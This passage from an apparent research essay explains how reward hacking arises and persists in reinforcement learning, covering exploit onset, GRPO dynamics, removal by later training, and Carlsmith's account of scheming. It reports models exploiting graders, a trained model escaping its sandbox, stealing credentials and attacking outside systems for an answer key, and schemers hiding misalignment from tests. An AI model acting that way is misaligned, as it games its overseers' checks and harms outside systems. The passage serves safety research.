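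They also fitted a simulator to a few smaller training runs and used it to pick four promising problem orders from a hand-designed set. In real training, the onset of exploitation came on average 96.6% later with these orders than with four simpler ones, and the models solved 4.7% more problems honestly before it, in relative terms. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit, because one of the simpler orders put the problems most prone to exploits first. A later onset gives the developer more useful training before having to stop, but the model might still end up exploiting under any order if training continued.

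The exploit rate before training predicted the onset poorly. Some models that exploited more at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark. Generating more rollouts per problem made the onset earlier, presumably because a rare exploit is then more likely to appear and be reinforced.

### Policies with equal returns

In Deng and colleagues' experiment, an honest solution and a successful exploit both earn 3.5. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains three honest solutions, one exploit and 12 programs that compile but fail. The mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.30. The exploit and the honest solutions each have an advantage of +1.73, and the failures each have −0.58. GRPO therefore reinforces the exploit as strongly as each honest solution. Once every rollout either solves or exploits, all the advantages are zero, so the reward no longer changes the mixture.

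The mixture that remains depends on where training started. Take a single problem and a policy with three adjustable scores, one each for solving, exploiting and failing, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Solving and exploiting both earn 1, and failing earns 0. The expected policy-gradient update changes each score in proportion to p(r − J), where p is the behaviour's probability, r its reward and J the average reward. The gap between the scores for solving and exploiting then grows at a rate proportional to

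(p_solve − p_exploit)(1 − J)

so whichever behaviour is more common pulls further ahead, until J approaches 1.

| Behaviour | Start of run A | End of run A | Start of run B | End of run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | 4% | 96% | 2% | 3% |
| Exploiting | 2% | 3% | 4% | 96% |
| Failing | 94% | 1% | 94% | 1% |

Both runs end with an average reward of 0.99, so the final reward does not distinguish their policies. Slightly more training on one behaviour in an earlier stage would have determined which policy remained.

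When an agent trains on many problems, the strategy that leads early doesn't always win. One exploit may work on hundreds of problems, whereas an honest solution usually works on only one. Success with the exploit on one problem can therefore make the agent more likely to use it on all the others. The simulator by Deng and colleagues estimates this effect for each problem, which helps developers find the problems from which an exploit is most likely to spread.

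Policies can also behave identically throughout training and differ only afterwards. OpenAI gives the example of an image classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of disease. If one hospital's patients are mostly ill, both methods can give the right answer on the training images, but identifying the hospital fails when the classifier is used at a new one. Training on more images from the same hospitals would not correct this.

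### What later training removes

One reply is that continued training should remove habits from an earlier stage if they reduce reward. For example, after a developer fixes a checker, the exploit fails and training makes it less likely. Long-winded reasoning that no longer helps may also use up time the model needs for the task.

Training removes a habit more slowly as the habit becomes rare. Suppose a habit appears with a small probability p, lowers reward by δ each time, and depends on one parameter, its log-odds. Policy-gradient training then reduces p at a rate proportional to δp², so going from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as long as going from 10% to 1%. If the habit appears only in situations that training never includes, it doesn't lower the training reward, and it will disappear only if training on other tasks happens to change it. A habit that lowers reward during training can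 also persist because no small change improves it, like the crouch of POET's kneeling walker.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that after safety training on ordinary conversations, their model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested removal with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, which made it misbehave broadly, and then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of harmless, helpful conversation. Training on the full 10,000 removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, leaving about 0.1% of its answers to standard test questions misaligned. The rate rose to 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original model, when the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the earlier code.

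Mixing the two kinds of data was much less effective. A model trained on 20% flawed code and 80% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions in the code-like format, although it seemed well behaved on the standard questions. This suggests that finishing with harmless data removes more misalignment than mixing it in, but the two experiments were not matched for the amount of data.

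If the environment stays exploitable, further training can also bring an exploit back. In some long runs by Golechha and colleagues, the model learned to exploit, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and it then learned to exploit again, more robustly than before. They have no explanation yet.

Jose and Stastny provide direct evidence that an earlier stage of training can change what the same later training teaches. They first trained their model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploiting as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this would work like inoculation prompting, without needing a special prompt later. The model did come to speak favourably of exploits. But after it had learned to use them, its misalignment scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents.

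Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between exploiting and misbehaviour. The documents had already raised misalignment on one test before reinforcement learning began, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

Developers now intervene before and during reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, describes an earlier training stage with added examples designed to counter exploits. Before training, the company also has an agent search the environments for exploits, then repairs those the agent finds. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single training run, even though the developers had already audited the environments.

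Repairing a task during a training run creates an accidental curriculum, because the model trains on the exploitable version before the repaired one. After the repair, the exploit no longer earns reward on that task, but what the model has learned may carry over to other tasks that still have faults.

### Small steps towards scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers a more serious outcome, in which a model aims for reward in training in order to gain power later, for itself or other AI systems. Carlsmith calls such a model a *schemer*. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* also aims for reward, but it values some part of the reward process for its own sake and only within the current episode. Carlsmith gave a rough, subjective probability of 25% that standard training would produce a schemer if the model were goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level, and understood its own situation.

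In one path to scheming, training turns an ordinary model into a schemer because a schemer would earn more reward. Carlsmith raises a serious objection. Training changes a network in tiny steps, and each step has to improve the reward. A model that is only partly a schemer may earn no more than before, so training may never take the first steps. He doesn't think the objection is decisive, and compares it to the mistaken intuition that eyes could not have evolved.

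A change of tasks could, in principle, get around this obstacle. Let g be the strength of a long-term goal and s the strength of the reasoning that links this goal to good performance in training, both between 0 and 1. Suppose they help only in combination, and each has a small cost:

J = gs − 0.1g − 0.1s

The return is 0.8 when s and g are both 1, and 0 when both are 0. But near zero, raising either one lowers the return, so training pushes small values of either back to zero. Suppose a stage of long projects is added that rewards g by itself until it reaches 1. When the original tasks return, the slope for s is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so s rises quickly. Once s is above 0.1, the slope for g is also positive, and both end up at 1. Carlsmith thinks training on long tasks makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely.

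The formula assumes that scheming earns a higher return than honest work. If an honest model already earns the maximum return, a schemer can at best equal it, so training cannot increase the return by moving towards scheming.

The objection about small steps also doesn't apply if a long-term goal arises for another reason, such as being useful early in training. The model could begin to scheme later, once it understood that it was in training. Carlsmith notes that, if training is path-dependent enough, this goal could become locked in even if training would otherwise favour a different kind of model.

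A schemer's behaviour in training would also reveal little about its ultimate goal, because many different long-term goals would give it the same reason to perform well. However, scheming requires extra reasoning, which may lower performance. Before a model understands its situation, training also penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it sacrifices reward. Through either effect, continued training might remove such a goal.

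Neither of Anthropic's two earlier studies tests this account. In the curriculum by Denison and colleagues, each trained stage directly rewarded the behaviour it taught, and the model generalised from those exploits to tampering in a test that gave no training reward. A curriculum would cross a low-reward barrier if direct training on the final task failed, but training through the intermediate stages reached a policy that earned more on it.

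Tampering also raises the reward in the current episode, so a model could do it without any long-term goal. The hidden aims and sabotage that MacDiarmid and colleagues found look more like scheming, but they appeared in tests of a model that had already learned to exploit its tasks. The study doesn't show that the model performed well in training because it planned to gain power later.

A larger experiment at Anthropic found severe misbehaviour without evidence of scheming. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. One simulation was based on the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The checkpoint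 they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

The trained model appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader and misbehaving would not have earned high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage or reward seeking beyond the episode, and classify the model as a reward-on-the-episode seeker.

This is some evidence that practice on exploitable tasks doesn't readily produce schemers, but behavioural tests have limited power to detect them. A schemer would try to appear well behaved, and Qi and colleagues report that even their reward seeker was hard to recognise as misaligned in ordinary alignment tests. OpenAI points out that a model may value a grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other objective, such as avoiding modification. If both kinds of model earn the same reward throughout training, the developer can't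 tell from the reward which kind it has.
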